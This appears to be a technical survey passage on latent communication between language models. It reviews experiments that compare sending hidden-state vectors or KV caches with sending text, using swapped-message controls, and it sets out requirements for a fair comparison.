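Extra vectors can help the receiver even if they contain no new information. They give it more positions to compute with, much as repeating "Let me think." raised the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Flash. They can also act like an instruction, changing how long the receiver reasons or how it formats its answer. When both models receive the same question, the vectors may only contain information the receiver could have computed itself.

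Training a converter can also improve the receiver in the same way as fine-tuning, so a gain in accuracy may not come from the sender's message. In *Draft-KV*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) found this effect in Cache-to-Cache (C2C), which merges a converted version of the sender's cache into the receiver's. With two models of about half a billion parameters, C2C raised the receiver's accuracy by 12.29 points on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. When the receiver was given messages that the sender had produced for unrelated questions, its accuracy was 0.47 points higher than with messages for the correct questions, so the sender's work on the question had contributed nothing measurable.

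### Four messages for the same question

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, separated these explanations in a system called LatentMAS. Its agents are copies of one model with different roles. The earlier agents reason in hidden states and pass their caches to a final agent, which answers. Zhang and Emu compared four conditions:

- The final agent receives no message.
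- It receives a message that the sender produced for another question in the same benchmark.
- It generates a message for itself, with the same amount of computation as the sender.
- It receives the sender's message for the right question.

If A is accuracy in each condition, the overall effect of the message divides into two parts:

A(right) − A(none) = [A(other) − A(none)] + [A(right) − A(other)].

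The first bracket is the effect of a message about the wrong question. The second is what the right content adds. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the result in percentage points was

−1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17.

From the total alone, the message seems to do almost nothing. In fact, a message about another question did considerable harm, and the right content made up for most of it. For the same model on MATH-500, the result was

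15.00 = 8.33 + 6.67,

so more than half of a large gain remained when the message concerned a different problem. One possible reason is that the system had only 2,048 tokens for each answer and unfinished answers counted as wrong. A message that shortened the final agent's reasoning could then raise accuracy whatever it was about.

| Benchmark and model | Questions | Overall effect | Message for another question | Right content |
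|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4 billion | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8 billion | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, 4 billion | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8 billion | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On GSM8K, both parts changed sign in the larger model, but 60 questions are too few to conclude much. Even the 6.67 points on MATH-500 have a wide 95% interval, from 0.42 to 12.50, and the interval for the larger model's 1.88 points includes zero.

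The self-generated message divides the value of the right content again:

A(right) − A(other) = [A(self) − A(other)] + [A(right) − A(self)].

For the smaller model on GSM8K, this gives 5.17 = 7.17 − 2.00. The final agent did about as well with its own message as with the sender's, so the right content helped but did not have to come from another agent. The larger model's results on MATH-500 are harder to explain. The final agent scored ten points higher with the sender's message than with its own, but only 1.88 points higher than with a message about another problem. It therefore did about eight points worse with its own message about the right problem than with the sender's message about the wrong one. If messages helped mainly through their content, the agent should have done better with its own message.

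None of the four conditions uses a written message, so the audit measures how much the vectors' content matters but not how much information would be lost by sending text instead.

### Larger samples and private facts

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) repeated the swap in LatentMAS with 500 questions per condition and five runs in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy on GSM8K was 1.52 points higher when the model received the right message than when it received one meant for another question. The difference with Qwen3-8B was 0.00 points. The settings differed from Zhang and Emu's, but these results suggest that the estimate of 5.17 points was too high and that the reversal in the larger model was mostly noise.

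The study also shows why random numbers are a poor substitute for a swapped message. On medical exam questions, swapping the cache lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 0.4 points and setting it to zero lowered it by 14.7, but with a cache of random numbers the model answered no questions correctly. When Peng and colleagues used random vectors as a control for StateBridge, average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 48.8%, and they concluded that the method's gains did not come simply from adding vectors. But random vectors can disrupt a receiver in ways that a normal message about another question would not.

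The swap made a large difference when the sender had information that the receiver lacked. Cheng and colleagues gave the sender four invented names, each paired with an invented word. The receiver saw one of the words and had to pick the matching name from four options. They tested LatentMAS, C2C and KVComm, which passes on the cache from only some of the layers (11 of 36 here):

| System and receiver | Right vectors | Swapped vectors | Facts copied as text |
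|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, Qwen3-8B | 100% | 11% | 100% |
| LatentMAS, Mistral-Nemo-12B | 85% | 24% | 99.9% |
| KVComm, Qwen3-8B | 32% | 23% | 99.8% |
| C2C, Qwen3-8B | 23% | 23% | 99.8% |

Copying the facts into the receiver's prompt worked at least as well as sending vectors in every case. The text column does not test how well the sender would have described the facts, because the experimenters copied them word for word. But the other columns show that vectors can lose information too, either in conversion or because the receiver cannot use them. Comparing vectors with text therefore gives the difference between two losses:

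accuracy with vectors − accuracy with text = loss with text − loss with vectors.

A difference of zero could mean that neither method loses anything or that both lose the same amount.

*Share the Symbol, Not the Vector* (2026) obtained better transfer between different models with messages made of discrete symbols, which each receiver turns into directions in its own hidden states. Success rates were 72–98% across 25 pairs of different models, and assigning the symbols to the wrong directions reduced them to at most 4.4%. A receiver can therefore benefit from information inserted into its hidden states even when the message contains none of the sender's vectors.

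### The same draft as text and as vectors

Wu and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison. In their own system, the sender drafts an answer, and the receiver gets either the text of the draft or the keys and values that the sender computed while writing it. Only a small converter between the two models is trained. Over five multiple-choice benchmarks and seven pairs of models, the vectors beat the text in 33 of 35 cases, by an average of 5.85 points. This time the content of the vectors mattered. With Qwen3-8B as the sender and the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B as the receiver, accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 78.0% with the right vectors, 36.4% with swapped vectors, 72.1% with the written draft, and 37.5% for the receiver alone.

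Most of the six-point loss with text seems to have occurred when the small receiving model read the words. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the answers in the drafts were right 92.8% of the time. The receiver reached only 84.7% after reading those drafts, and 93.8% with the vectors. Averaged over the five benchmarks, accuracy was 8.1 points higher with the vectors than with the text, but the difference would have been only 1.9 points if the receiver had always copied the draft's answer. With the more capable Qwen3-4B as the receiver, the vectors' lead over text was 2.1 points.

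Some of the remaining lead may come from training. The researchers trained the converter on science questions with known answers, while the receiver had no comparable training in reading drafts.

When each model has only half of the evidence, copying the draft's answer would not be enough. In these tests, the vectors beat the text in all 14 cases, by an average of 6.4 points. With Qwen3-8B sending to Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the receiver scored 42.7% alone, 41.7% with the draft and 45.1% with the vectors. But the drafts were attempts to answer the question, so they could easily leave out evidence that the receiver needed. A message that listed the sender's evidence would be a better test of what text can convey.

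### Requirements for a fair comparison

To estimate how much information is lost by sending text instead of hidden states, an experimenter should use the same sender and receiver for both and take both messages from the same computation, as Wu and colleagues did. If one sender reasons for thousands of steps and the other writes a short plan, the difference in results also reflects how much reasoning each sender did. The receiver should also have the same opportunity to reason in both conditions, so if the vectors give it extra positions to compute with, the text condition should include a comparable amount of filler.

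The text condition also needs as much care as the vector condition. Researchers should tell the sender what the receiver has to decide, give it enough space to explain, and ask it to include its evidence and uncertainty. If the vector system is trained, the text system should get the same training. *HyLaT* (2026), which combines vectors and text, includes a text-only version trained on the same data for this reason.

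Finally, both conditions need swapped messages, so that the comparison counts only the value of the right content:

[vectors(right) − vectors(swapped)] − [text(right) − text(swapped)].

In an invented example, a receiver scores 80% with the right vectors and 74% with swapped ones, and 77% with the right text and 71% with swapped text. Vectors score three points higher than text, but the right content adds six points in both cases, so the estimated difference in loss is zero.

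Swapped messages can mislead the receiver as well as deprive it of information. In Cheng and colleagues' test with private facts, about 64% of Qwen3-8B's answers followed the swapped facts, which lowered accuracy to 11%, below the 25% expected from guessing. With messages containing irrelevant facts, accuracy was 24%. Including both controls would show how much of the correct message's apparent benefit comes from the swapped message misleading the receiver.

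To express the result in bits, the experimenter also has to record the probability the receiver assigns to the correct answer in each condition. A probe on the sender's hidden states could reveal information that neither condition captured.
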